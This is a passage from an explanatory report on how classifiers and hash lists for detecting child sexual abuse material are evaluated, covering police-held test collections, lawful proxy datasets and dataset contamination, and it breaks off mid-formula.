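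The moderators also knew that they were checking a list of confirmed CSAM, which could have made them inclined to agree. Concentrix does not mention planting lawful images among the files to check their attention, or say how often the two moderators disagreed. In Kloess and colleagues' research, coders who saw a mixture of legal and illegal images disagreed much more. Part of that difference is probably due to the images themselves, because NCMEC's triple review should keep most doubtful images off the list.

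Concentrix donated the audit, which NCMEC values at $300,000, so it may have had an interest in a favourable result. But a commercial auditor would not obviously have been better, since NCMEC would have paid it. Both NCMEC and Concentrix say that NCMEC gave the moderators no direction once the review had begun.

The 99.99% is the share of list entries that are correct. The share of matches that are correct could be different, because a wrongly listed picture causes false matches only when people share it, and one popular lawful picture could cause thousands. The audit also does not show how much CSAM is missing from the list, and it does not cover every list in use. NCMEC hosts several hash-sharing schemes, and Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* explains that companies' databases can include material that platforms identified themselves.

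Apple had no access to the images behind NCMEC's hashes, so it planned two safeguards against a faulty list. It would use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied separately, and its own staff would confirm that the matched photographs were CSAM before reporting anyone. Outside auditors could also have checked that Apple had added nothing to the organisations' hashes. This audit would show where the hashes came from, but it would not catch a harmless picture that two organisations had both listed.

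### Testing a classifier on matched images

Hash matching misses new images, usually even when they show a child who already appears in a listed image. Photographs taken moments apart are a partial exception. Steinebach found that they could have similar hashes, though the example he shows fell outside the threshold he recommends.

A platform already has uploads that match a hash list, so it could run its classifier on them and report recall as the share the classifier flags. The labels would be unusually reliable because a custodian has reviewed the images behind the hashes, but the matched uploads would be a biased sample of CSAM. It is also uncertain whether American law allows this use of reported images.

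An image enters the sample only if it has reached a custodian, passed review and then turned up again. The sample therefore consists of older material that people are still sharing, and NCMEC says offenders often trade such images for years. Widely shared images also count more than once. If one image makes up 500 of 1,000 matched uploads, the classifier's score on that image determines half of the result. Apple's rule of using only hashes that two organisations had both supplied would have strengthened the bias, because an image that reaches both is more likely to have circulated widely.

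Reviewers also bias the test set when they leave out images because they cannot be sure of the person's age. This removes many of the teenagers whose ages both people and classifiers find hard to judge. If the classifier was trained on the same images, a high score could also reflect memorization.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 95% of known CSAM and 60% of new CSAM. A test on uploads found by hash matching gives a recall of 95%. If a quarter of the CSAM on the platform is new, the true recall is about 86%. But the platform already finds most of the known images by matching, so the classifier's benefit depends mainly on its 60% recall on new images, which the test does not measure.

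Testers can reduce some of these problems by counting each image once, keeping images from the same series together, and using only images that custodians listed after the developer finished collecting training data. But a recently listed image may be years old, and it has still been through the same review.

These tests also cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. If most of the matched images contain nudity, a program that detects only nudity will achieve high recall. The tester cannot score the images without nudity separately, because a hash does not show what is in a picture. Apple's pornography result does not help either. NeuralHash produced no false matches because none of those pictures was close to a listed one, and it would have done the same on half a million pictures of furniture. Adult pornography is a much harder test for a classifier, which has to judge what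 a picture shows.

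## How can a classifier be tested on real material without the developer seeing it?

A classifier has to score the images themselves, not their hashes, so a test on real CSAM has to take place where the material can lawfully be kept. In a custodian-run test, the developer sends the software to a police force or another authorised body, whose staff run it on images they already hold and return only the results. Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *CSA-Graphs* for a collection kept by Brazil's Federal Police. By their count, more studies have used this collection than any other collection of real CSAM.

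### From the developer's computer to the custodian's

Before testing, the developer and the custodian need to agree on which images the software will process, what counts as a positive, which results may leave the building and who may publish them. They should also agree on the threshold, because one that works on lawful images may be wrong for illegal ones. *Human-Centric Perception for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 study that introduced the Brazilian collection suggested lowering the threshold of an adult-pornography classifier to 0.1 so that it would catch more images of children. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the results will make the software look better than it is. The custodian can prevent this by reporting recall and the false-positive rate at a range of thresholds, which reveals nothing about any single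 image.

The developer then packages the software for somebody else to run. Vitorino, Avila and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography*, put their classifier in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds everything the program needs and isolates it from the rest of the system. The package has to run entirely on the custodian's equipment, which may be modest. Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying by Proxy*, chose an older version of one image model partly for this reason. They also compressed the 7,041 numbers their main system computes for each image to 753, with no loss of accuracy in cross-validation.

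In *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020), Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues timed a pornography classifier on different hardware, using 6,000 lawful images. The classifier is one module of 4NSEEK, a European police tool. The fastest graphics card took 58 seconds, a rate of just under three hours per million images. The fastest ordinary processor took 443 seconds, or about twenty hours per million, and an ordinary processor running Windows took 1,299 seconds, or about sixty hours per million. Police may have only a short time to search a device before they decide whether to detain its owner, so they can't use a classifier that takes sixty hours.

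Speed hardly matters for a test on two thousand images, so a developer could submit a large model. But if the developer then gives the police a smaller, faster one, the model the police use hasn't been tested.

Since the developer can't watch the run, a crash on an unusual file may take weeks of messages with a busy officer to resolve. Coelho and colleagues propose a protocol in which the police run their evaluation last, after the researchers have chosen, built and tested their method on lawful data. A rehearsal on lawful images should catch most crashes, particularly if the custodian has published the file types, colour modes and resolutions to expect.

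Authorised staff run the package next. In Laranjeira and colleagues' 2022 study, a single Federal Police officer handled all the sensitive data. While the software ran, the officer made spot checks to confirm that the values it computed were valid and belonged to the right images. Without such checks, a mix-up between files and labels could produce a believable but meaningless score.

Before any results go to the developer, someone has to check that they contain no trace of the images. Ernesto and colleagues made charts that show each image as a point, with images the software treats as similar close together. One version showed the images themselves and had to stay with the police, so an officer studied it and told the researchers what the images in each cluster had in common. One cluster, mostly CSAM, consisted of images with no face or with faces that were hard to detect. This was a useful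 clue because the part of the system that estimates age works only on faces. Log files and error messages need the same check, since they can contain file names.

### Brazil's benchmark and its label rule

The Brazilian collection is the Region-based Annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD). The Federal Police holds all 2,138 images, which include CSAM, adult pornography, ordinary photographs of people, and scenes without people. Its computer forensic specialists drew boxes around people, faces and unclothed parts of the body, and recorded each person's estimated age range, apparent gender and degree of nudity or sexual interaction.

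The specialists did not label any image as CSAM. Researchers derive that label from the annotations with a rule, under which an image is CSAM if it shows a child up to 13 years old together with nudity or sexual activity. (Laranjeira and colleagues gave a slightly narrower version in 2022, with children under 13 and at least one person fully nude or engaged in sexual activity.)

Because RCPD labels images by a written rule, anyone can see why an image received its label, and a researcher who prefers a different age limit can ask for new labels without anyone looking at the images again. In contrast, researchers who work with seized hard drives or hotline reports often count every image in them as CSAM, including any that the police judged partly by context.

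But the rule differs from the law. Brazilian law also protects adolescents, whereas the rule treats a sexual image of a 15-year-old as a negative, so flagging it counts as an error. Researchers presumably count any such images in the set as adult pornography. An image that sexualises a fully clothed child is also a negative. The broader version of the rule would make an innocent photograph of a toddler in the bath a positive. The police could use the age annotations to report results for teenagers separately, which would show how much this difference matters.

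The police built RCPD for testing finished software, so it originally had no fixed division into training and test images. Some researchers tested on the whole set, while others chose their own splits and trained on part of it, so their scores were hard to compare. In 2026 Ernesto and colleagues drew up fixed splits, which the Federal Police has added to the dataset. They reserved 20% of the images for the final test and published the code that generates the splits.

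Results from Ernesto and colleagues show why a reserved test set is useful. They combined up to seven existing models that recognise things like nudity, pose, objects and scenes, and tried every combination on a validation set, a separate group of images used to choose between versions. The best combination reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on the validation set, the figure in the paper's abstract, but 87.0% on the reserved test images. Some drop is normal, because the best of more than a hundred combinations owes part of its score to luck, so the test figure is the better guide for a buyer.

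The test set is also small. The published scores imply that it has 428 images, 156 of them CSAM. The combined system found 84.0% of these and a general-purpose image model found 86.5%, a difference of four images. With so few positives, a recall of 84% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the test can't show which finds more.

The splits may also let a classifier succeed by recognising people it saw in training. Ernesto and colleagues balanced the splits by label but do not mention keeping all the pictures of one person in the same split. The officer who studied the charts noticed that one model often placed images of the same individual together, so the collection does contain several pictures of some people.

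### What outsiders can learn from aggregate statistics

A developer can learn little about the test images from a classifier's score. Laranjeira and colleagues wanted researchers to know more about RCPD without seeing any of it or adding to the specialists' workload. Their method uses existing software to describe every image on the police's servers. The software estimates people's age, gender and skin tone, looks for pornography, names objects and scenes, and measures brightness and sharpness. Only summaries leave the servers, such as histograms, counts of how often two features occur together, and a measure of how strongly those features are linked.

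That measure is normalised pointwise mutual information. For a feature $x$ and a label $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{nPMI}_y = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\ln P(y)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of images with the feature, $P(y)$ the share with the label, and $P(x,y)$ the share with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a custodian holds 1,000 images, of which 400 are CSAM and 300 are unusually dark. If darkness had nothing to do with the label, about 120 images would be both dark and CSAM. The custodian counts 180. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.18 / (0.3 × 0.4), or 1.5, and the result is 0.405 / 0.916, or about 0.44. A value of 0 would mean that the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 would mean that every dark image is CSAM.

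This result tells the developer that darkness predicts the label in this collection. In the example, 60% of the dark images are CSAM, compared with 31% of the others. A classifier could use darkness as a shortcut, so the developer has reason to ask for recall and the false-positive rate on dark and bright images separately. If the classifier misses far more of the bright CSAM images, it may be relying on darkness, although bright images could also be harder for other reasons. Laranjeira and colleagues hoped to build a tool that would let researchers submit a classifier and break down its results in this way. In 2022 they were still waiting for the police and a university ethics board to approve an earlier version that would show only the dataset.

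Errors in the software that produces the statistics make them less accurate. On RCPD, the scene model often wrongly labeled images "clean room" and "ice floe". A developer can suspect errors this odd without seeing the images, but if the model had confused bedrooms with hotel rooms, only someone with access to the images could have noticed. Also, a count of one describes a single picture, so a custodian may want to set a minimum size for any group it reports.

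Laranjeira and colleagues also withhold dense features, the long series of numbers in which a neural network summarises an image, and advise others to do the same. Other researchers could use these numbers to train and compare classifiers without needing the images. But the numbers contain far more detail than a label such as "indoors", and the team fears that someone could use them with modern image generators to produce synthetic abuse material. Their paper reports only aggregate results, except for a few six-by-six-pixel patches of skin that illustrate how the software measured skin tone.

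By 2026 several of the same researchers had decided that they could safely release some data about individual images. Caetano and colleagues converted each of the 1,630 RCPD images that show people into two diagrams. A scene graph lists the objects and how they relate to each other, such as a cup in front of a person. It uses a fixed vocabulary of 150 kinds of object and 50 relations, none specific to abuse. A skeleton graph records the positions of up to 17 points on each body. The researchers reviewed the graphs by hand before release, and anyone who wants them must state their purpose and affiliation and accept a use policy.

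Outside researchers can use these graphs to repeat an experiment on data derived from real CSAM without going through the police. Caetano and colleagues trained a classifier on both kinds of graph, and it found about 75% of the CSAM. But researchers can't use the graphs to test an ordinary image classifier, which needs pixels, and the graphs contain any mistakes the graph software made. Caetano and colleagues also acknowledge that criminals might use the data to look for CSAM in large image collections.

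### Arrangements in other countries

Custodians in Poland and Spain have also allowed tests on real images, with different divisions of the work:

| Country | Who held the images | Who ran what | What the researchers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Federal Police | Police staff ran code or finished software | Scores, aggregate statistics, an officer's descriptions |
| Poland | The Dyżurnet hotline | Researchers trained and tested models remotely on an isolated server | Aggregate results, and a view of the lawful images |
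| Spain | Police or the national cybersecurity institute | Authorised staff handled the CSAM in tests of pornography and age classifiers | Accuracy figures |

In Poland, Gutfeter and colleagues could start each run themselves, so they could try many versions of a model without asking an officer for help each time. This made training on the real images practical. The drawback is that researchers who keep adjusting a model using the same images will gradually fit it to those particular images. To avoid relying on one lucky split of the data, the team repeated each test ten times, holding back about a fifth of the images each time, but they had no separate collection for a final check.

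The Spanish work centres on INCIBE, the country's national cybersecurity institute. Laranjeira and colleagues report that a 2017 comparison of pornography classifiers used images from the Spanish police, while Caetano and colleagues list INCIBE as the source. The best classifier was a free program from Yahoo, which was more than 87% accurate even though its developers had trained it only on adult pornography. In a 2021 test, researchers put 5,000 CSAM images into a collection of about 2.2 million. Researchers can measure a false-positive rate of a few in a million with that many negatives, but not with the roughly 1,300 in RCPD.

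Australian researchers have tried to make access less dependent on local partnerships. In *Laying foundations for effective machine learning in law enforcement*, Janis Dalins and co-authors including Carman (2018) designed a set of labels that police in different countries could share. They also announced an "illicit data airlock", then under construction, which was meant to give researchers around the world a reliably labelled dataset and the computers to process it. Outside groups could then test different classifiers on the same images under the same conditions. Dalins and co-authors had more than 100,000 images from 13 Australian Federal Police cases, labelled by severity. Their study is still the only one in Caetano and colleagues' 2026 list to have used that collection.

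Thorn, an American non-profit that makes a widely used CSAM classifier, relies on a network of partners. Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier* describes shared standards for labelling data and says that moderators review the images the classifier flags, and that the classifier learns from the ones they confirm. Safe Online, which has given Thorn $1 million over four years, says the users include 19 technology companies and 400 law enforcement agencies. Safe Online does not say who held the images used to train or test the classifier, who ran the tests or how often the classifier was wrong. The moderators' feedback can't measure recall, because they never see the images that the classifier misses.

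### The costs of keeping the images inside

The most obvious drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the work without the custodian's help. RCPD is unusually open to outsiders, since its creators published a police contact and the technical details a developer needs to submit ready-to-run software. Caetano and colleagues count seven earlier studies that used it. João Macedo, who works for the Federal Police and led the 2018 study that introduced the dataset, is an author of all seven. In Poland, the hotline and the researchers belong to the same institute.

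Close ties of this kind probably made the tests possible, and they give no reason to suspect the results. But they mean the same mistake, such as an error in how the police's computers load the files, could affect every published score without anyone noticing. A custodian could reduce this risk by running one well-known public model for every applicant, so that each new group can check whether the model gets its usual result.

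The collections are also separate. Caetano and colleagues list thirteen that contain real CSAM, from Brazil, Australia, the United States, Spain, Malta and elsewhere in Europe, and eleven of them appear in only one study. The thirteen range from a few hundred images to more than two million and use different definitions of CSAM. Ernesto and colleagues mention three other groups that report accuracies of 93.1%, 88% and 92.7%, each on its own data. These figures don't show which classifier is best, because the group with the highest accuracy may have had the easiest images. A fair comparison would require every custodian to run the same classifiers.

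Labels are scarce because someone has to look at each image. In Poland, hotline staff first put each image in a general category and then, in a slower second stage, draw boxes around people and body parts and record age, sex and activity. They had completed both stages for only 7,688 of 19,266 images. Coelho and colleagues argue that researchers should not ask police for more labels, given the mental health crisis in the units that investigate these crimes. They prefer methods that can learn from a few examples.

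The need to limit people's exposure to the images also limits how much researchers can learn about a classifier's mistakes. The software can run without anyone seeing the images, but someone has to look at them to spot-check results or describe errors. An agreement could reduce this exposure by limiting the officer to opening a small random sample of the missed images, or to comparing missed and detected images using existing annotations.

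### Why some tested models cannot be released

A model that has only been tested can go back to its developer, because scoring images does not change it. Training changes a model, and people can sometimes recover training data from the finished version, which could expose the children in the images again. Coelho and colleagues add that even privacy-protecting training methods can reveal general statistics about the data. They say the British government prohibits training on CAID for this reason, even when the police do the work.

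This is a loss because training on real images improves accuracy. Caetano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vitorino and colleagues in which Yahoo's pornography model reached 77.5% accuracy on real CSAM, while a model further trained on such images reached 85.5%. Researchers must therefore choose between a better classifier that stays with the police and a weaker one that other people can examine.

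Ernesto and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by dividing their system in two. The models that recognise features such as nudity, scenes and pose were never trained on CSAM, and anyone can download them. Only a small final program, which combines their outputs into a decision, was trained on the real images. The researchers do not release this program, partly to avoid giving criminals a tool for finding CSAM.

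Other researchers can therefore inspect every part of the system except the one that decides how much nudity, scene or apparent age counts towards the result. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to examine that part first. Ernesto and colleagues publish each model's average influence on the decisions, but an auditor who wants to know how the complete system classifies a particular kind of picture, even a lawful one, has to ask whoever holds the final program to run it.

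## What can lawful stand-in datasets measure?

A custodian of illegal images can run someone else's classifier only occasionally. Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, limited themselves to one run of one model on police images, so they had to compare their models beforehand on public pictures. An auditor without a custodian's help has only public pictures. These can test part of a classifier's job, such as recognizing that a photograph shows a child. In a few cases, researchers have also run the same model on real abuse images, which shows how far to trust its score on lawful ones.

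### Proxy tasks

Coelho and colleagues call the lawful substitute a proxy task. They define it as a sub-task related to recognising CSAM, such as estimating age, detecting nudity or naming the kind of room, combined with the restrictions that come with the real images. These restrictions are few labelled examples, limited computing power, as little contact as possible between the model and the images, and a distribution shift between public pictures and CSAM. They note that earlier researchers often chose a sub-task without considering the restrictions.

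A tester can imitate some of these restrictions with lawful pictures, for example by giving the model only five labelled examples of each class or by choosing badly lit photographs. The distribution shift is harder to imitate because the tester would have to know how the police images differ from public ones.

Their protocol has five steps. First, researchers talk to the police and read what is known about the real collections to find out which features matter. Second, they define the proxy task, with its datasets and scoring rules. Third, they measure how well the best existing methods do on that task, and fourth, they design their own method. Finally, the police run the finished model on CSAM, and the results inform the next round of discussions.

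Only the fifth step tests whether the proxy was a good choice. A developer without a police partner has to stop after the fourth step, without knowing how the classifier's score on the proxy relates to its performance on CSAM.

### Adult pornography

Adult pornography is the usual stand-in for the sexual half of the label. Early tools looked for skin-coloured pixels, which worked poorly because a close-up of a face or a hand is also mostly skin. According to Coelho and colleagues, a 2014 study found that such detectors easily confused CSAM with legal pornography. Later classifiers learned from labelled examples, and the best known is Yahoo's free one.

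Al-Nabki and colleagues, who timed this classifier for a European police tool, also measured its accuracy. Their paper's title describes an evaluation for child sexual abuse detection, but they used no abuse images. They tested the classifier on 6,000 pictures from a public pornography database, half of them pornographic. Some of the non-pornographic pictures showed a lot of skin, and some of the pornographic ones showed hardly any, so the test could show whether a classifier only measures bare skin.

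Accuracy was 74%, where guessing would get 50%. The paper also gives a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 score of 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For any one class, the F1 score must lie between precision and recall, but here it is below both. The published figures must therefore be averages over the pornographic and the other images. They imply that the classifier got roughly 93% of one class right and only about 55% of the other. The paper does not say which class was which, so a police unit deciding whether to install the tool cannot tell whether it raised a false alarm on nearly half of the harmless pictures or missed nearly half of the pornography.

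The classifier's scores on real CSAM in Brazil and Spain (77.5% and over 87%) were both higher than this. That does not necessarily mean CSAM is easier to recognise, because the three tests used different negatives, and Al-Nabki and colleagues' set included difficult ones. So a classifier's score on adult pornography is neither an upper nor a lower limit on its score on CSAM.

The mix of pornography in the test set matters too. Gutfeter and colleagues divide sexually explicit images into sexual activity and sexual posing, and say that posing can be hard to tell from neutral nudity. In the Polish hotline's annotated images, which include adult pornography, 35% of all images show posing and 29% show activity. A test set of mostly sexual activity would leave out many of the harder cases. Testers can avoid this by labelling the two kinds separately and reporting recall for each.

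An auditor can also run a finished CSAM classifier on adult pornography. If everyone pictured is an adult, every flag is a false alarm. Many false alarms would suggest that the classifier relies on nudity or sexual content, or that it is bad at judging age. Very few would be good evidence that nudity alone does not trigger it. The test does not show how well the classifier finds abuse images with little or no nudity, because the test set contains no such images.

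### Photographs of children

The label also depends on whether the picture shows a child, which can be tested with ordinary photographs. Most public datasets for this purpose contain only faces. Some also group ages into bands that span 18, such as 10 to 19 or 15 to 20, so they cannot test the boundary at 18.

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader benchmark called ICCWD. The researchers started with about 2.3 million captioned web images from a Google collection, used software to keep those that seemed to show people, and drew 10,000 at random. Two of the researchers labelled every image. They judged by apparent age and answered "child" whenever they thought it more likely than not that someone in the picture was under 18. Drawings, statues and bodies without a visible face also counted.

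The benchmark's labellers marked 1,675 images as showing a child and 8,262 as not, and could not agree on the remaining 63. Their reported kappa of about 0.98 is far above the 0.39 to 0.73 that Kloess and colleagues found for illegal images, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A kappa of 0.98 is what 63 disagreements in 10,000 would produce, so it measures agreement after the labellers had discussed their differences, whereas Kloess and colleagues' coders worked alone. The benchmark also excludes the 63 disputed images from scoring, and these mostly show people whose age was hard to judge. It therefore provides little evidence about how classifiers perform on images of teenagers and young adults, which cause the most difficulty in police work.

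The first tests cost about $12 in fees for two commercial services. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the captions, and an Amazon service estimated an age range for each face. Under the stricter of two rules, a picture counted as showing a child if the low end of any face's age range was below 18.

| Method | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 45.9% | 3.3% |
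| Faces only | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Either of the two | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest detection rate in a later comparison | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The 75.3% figure depends on having a caption, and captions in this collection are unusually clean. Police searching a laptop often have no caption, so the 64.1% figure is more relevant to them. Raising the age threshold finds more of the child images, but only up to a limit. The Amazon service found no face in 15.5% of them, so it could find at most 84.5%, and reaching that limit meant flagging 72.1% of the pictures without children.

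The cluster of faceless images in the Brazilian police collection suggests that missing faces would probably matter at least as much with real material. A test set made only of portraits can't reveal this weakness, and neither can a recall figure that leaves out the face detector's misses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a field test in which recall covers only the children whose faces the software had found, although most of the cameras rarely provided a usable face.

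The last row of the table comes from *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, in which Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AI developers could remove every picture of a child from image generators' training data. According to an institute article by Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, they evaluated more than twenty methods, which found about 94% of the images containing children, and the most accurate methods needed a lot of computing.

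The article leaves out the false alarms. At the 93.9% setting, the detector also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without a child, and only 35.2% of the pictures it flagged showed one. It is still an improvement on the Amazon service, which could not reach 93.9% at any threshold. The false alarms may be acceptable for cleaning training data, since the developer only loses some harmless pictures. The same detector would be much less attractive as one half of a CSAM classifier, because if it mistook a third of the adults in legal pornography for children, it would rule out only two-thirds of those images. ICCWD samples ordinary web pictures, so results on it don't show whether the false-alarm rate on pornography would be higher or lower.

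### Indoor scenes

Valois and colleagues chose rooms as a proxy because offenders seldom record abuse in public places and investigators use the surroundings to understand an image. Public photographs of rooms are also plentiful and raise fewer problems than photographs of children. With advice from the Brazilian Federal Police, they built Places8, a set of about 408,000 pictures from a public scene collection, in eight classes: bathroom, bedroom, child's room, classroom, dressing room, living room, studio and swimming pool.

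The officers had asked for a class of photographic studios, but the public collection had none, so the researchers used television studios. In a small extra test, the resulting model recognised some photographic studios but often missed those with no visible lights or cameras. The officers said studio pictures of this kind are common in CSAM.

That extra test consisted of 80 pictures from web searches and from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes in 63 countries, many of them poor. The model got 62 right, or 77.5%, slightly above its 71.6% balanced accuracy on its own Places8 test images. With only 80 pictures, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so this is weak evidence that the model works well on unfamiliar homes. The individual mistakes are more useful. The model recognised all ten classrooms and all ten bathrooms but only four of the ten children's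 rooms, most of which it called bedrooms. It also called some living rooms and studios children's rooms. The researchers suspect that contrasting colours and the presence of children caused these errors, which would mean that the room model, too, had learned a shortcut.

The model did far worse on police images. Officers labelled 615 randomly chosen images, of which 392 showed an indoor scene. Another 118 were outdoors and 105 showed too little of the surroundings to label, so more than a third of the sample fell outside the proxy task. Coelho and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 36.7% on the indoor images, about half the public figure. Valois and colleagues had used Places8 to establish, with 98% confidence, that their training method beat the ordinary one by 2.2 percentage points. An advantage that small is of little use for choosing a police tool when accuracy falls by 35 points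 on police images.

Coelho and colleagues tried a different kind of model on the same eight classes. It learns from public data to turn a picture $x$ into a series of numbers $f(x)$ so that similar scenes get similar numbers. To name a room, it needs a few labelled reference images of each class $c$, here five. It averages their numbers and picks the class whose average is most similar to the new picture:

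$$p_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} f(x_{c,k}), \qquad \hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_c\, \cos\big(f(x),\, p_c\big)$$

Swapping the reference images does not change the model, so police can supply their own without training anything on CSAM. The researchers used this property to run two protocols. In the standard protocol, the reference images come from the same collection as the test images. In the other, they always come from a separate part of Places8. The researchers call this protocol comparable because its results can be compared with those of ordinary classifiers.

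| Test images | Reference images from the test collection | Reference images from a separate public set |
|---|---|---|
| Public (Places8) | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| Police (374 indoor images) | 63.4% | 43.4% (balanced accuracy) |

The choice of reference images made a difference of four points on public pictures and twenty on police pictures. The larger difference suggests that the model can often tell the rooms in police images apart, but that public photographs are poor examples of what those rooms look like. Using thirty labelled police images as references, five for each of the six rooms that occurred in the sample, recovered most of the loss.

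The twenty-point difference is only approximate. The 63.4% seems to be plain accuracy, which gives common rooms more weight than the balanced figure does. Guessing correctly was also easier with six rooms than with the eight in the public test. And if the police collection contains several pictures of one room, some reference images may show the same room as a test image, so the model only has to recognise it. The paper's 0.09-point margin of error reflects 10,000 repetitions on the same few hundred pictures. For a fresh sample of 374 images, the margin would be about five points.

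The officers had partly anticipated the problem. In early talks about the public collection, they told the researchers that its bedrooms and children's rooms often looked "perfect" or "magazine-like". An average of five such rooms may not closely resemble a small, badly lit bedroom. With public reference images, the model classified most of the living rooms in the police sample as bedrooms or children's rooms. The officers' remark took no extra work and exposed nobody to the images, and it pointed to a weakness that a score on 40,000 public test pictures could not reveal.

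The two studies also raise doubts about using a proxy to choose between models. Valois and colleagues' model scored slightly higher than Coelho and colleagues' newer model on public images under the comparable protocol (71.6% against 69.3%), but lower on police images (36.7% against 43.4%). Coelho and colleagues think their model is less specialised for Places8. This is plausible, because it used five pictures of each type of room, while the older model was trained on about 365,000 pictures. But the two models were tested on different, small samples of police images, so chance could account for part of the reversal.

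A room dataset can also be used to check whether a finished CSAM classifier relies on the scene, which is a separate question from whether scene features predict abuse. An auditor could run the classifier on pictures of empty rooms and compare the average score for each kind of room. This would reveal more than counting flags, since few empty rooms would score high enough to be flagged. If bedrooms consistently scored higher than classrooms, the classifier would be using the scene to some extent, as the Polish model apparently did with beds. Similar averages across rooms would be less informative, because a classifier that had learned to associate dim, untidy rooms with abuse might give every magazine-like bedroom a low score.

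### Synthetic images

Computer-generated pictures without sexual content avoid some of the problems of real photographs. Someone who builds a three-dimensional model of a room knows exactly what it contains and can produce pictures of it from any angle, all correctly labelled without manual work. Valois and colleagues added millions of such pictures to the data their models first used to learn about indoor scenes. On average, the models did about three percentage points better on Places8 without them, although the researchers were only 90% confident of the difference. They suspect that the synthetic pictures were too similar, since many showed the same modelled room.

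This experiment was about training, but the same problem could mislead a tester. A thousand views of ten rooms are closer to ten independent test images than to a thousand, so a margin of error that treats all thousand as independent would be far too small. A classifier may also react to the look of rendered surfaces, in which case the test measures its response to image style as well as to the scene.

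Kireev and colleagues list two public datasets of synthetic children's faces, the larger with about 188,000 images. The images are not photographs of real children, though image generators usually learn faces from photographs of real people. These datasets can test an age estimator on portraits, with the same limits as any other faces-only dataset.

### Consent and contamination

A dataset can be lawful even if the people pictured did not agree to be in it. Researchers who need children's faces have mostly gathered them from older datasets or from the web. Coelho and colleagues cite a 2019 UNICEF report that strongly advises against collecting children's images online without proper consent and safeguards for handling them. They raise this as a shortcoming of the research they build on but offer no solution.

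As a precaution, Kireev and colleagues publish ICCWD as a list of web addresses rather than pictures, so a picture removed from its original site also disappears from future downloads. They also limited the example pictures in their paper to public events, public figures and children whose faces are not visible. They admit that someone could misuse the list, but consider the added risk small because larger collections of children's pictures are already public. However, the right to take a picture down does little for a child who doesn't know that it is in the dataset, and nobody seems to have asked the parents for consent.

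This precaution also makes the benchmark less stable. By September 2024, about 32% of the original Google collection was no longer available at its listed addresses. ICCWD will shrink in the same way, so two classifiers tested a few years apart will not be tested on quite the same images. Testers can at least publish a list of the images they downloaded.

Contamination is a more serious problem, because a dataset that everyone believes to be lawful may contain CSAM. Researchers build nudity detectors with NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that hash matching and manual review had found nearly 680 images in NudeNet that the charity knows or suspects to be CSAM or other harmful material involving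 minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. The charity did not look for CSAM that was new to it, so the true number is probably higher.

Anyone had been able to download the collection from Academic Torrents since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Academic Torrents removed the identified images after the charity notified it, but this does not delete the copies on researchers' computers.

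An earlier case involved LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of web images that developers use to train image generators. The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory found at least 1,008 CSAM images among the linked images.

Contamination on this scale barely affects test scores, since 680 images are about one in a thousand, but it is a serious legal problem. After a public announcement, an American laboratory can hardly claim not to know what it holds, and 680 images are far too many for the defence of promptly destroying or reporting them.

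Contamination also makes it risky to inspect a classifier's errors. To find out why a CSAM classifier raises false alarms on adult pornography, a tester would normally open the highest-scoring images. In a contaminated set, those are the images most likely to be CSAM, which the classifier would be right to flag. Testers therefore need to agree in advance who may open such files, when to stop, and whom to notify.

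The Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends that people who distribute or use such datasets take steps to keep CSAM out, possibly with help from bodies that can verify images. It also wants users to have a way to report what they find, and ethics boards to ask where a project's data came from. Publishing hashes would make it easier to keep CSAM out. Kireev and colleagues released a PDQ hash for every image in ICCWD so that users could confirm they had downloaded the right images. A hotline with a PDQ list could compare it with those hashes without downloading any images, although this would find only known material.

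## Why can tests on the lawful parts not settle the whole?

Testing a classifier on photographs of children and on adult pornography covers both parts of the CSAM label, but only separately. Good results on both do not establish that the classifier will work on images that combine them. That conclusion requires an assumption about how the classifier treats the combination, and testers cannot check that assumption with lawful images.

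### Three cells out of four

Suppose that every picture shows either a child or an adult and is either sexual or not. Real pictures are less tidy, but the simple version is enough to show the problem. It gives a two-by-two design:

| | Not sexual | Sexual |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary photographs of adults | Adult pornography |
| Child | Ordinary photographs of children | CSAM |

A tester can lawfully collect pictures for three of these cells. The fourth stays empty unless a custodian runs the classifier on images it already holds. Let $a$ be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and let $s$ be 1 for a sexual picture and 0 for any other. The classifier's average score in each cell is then

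$$f(a,s) = b_0 + b_1 a + b_2 s + b_3\,a s$$

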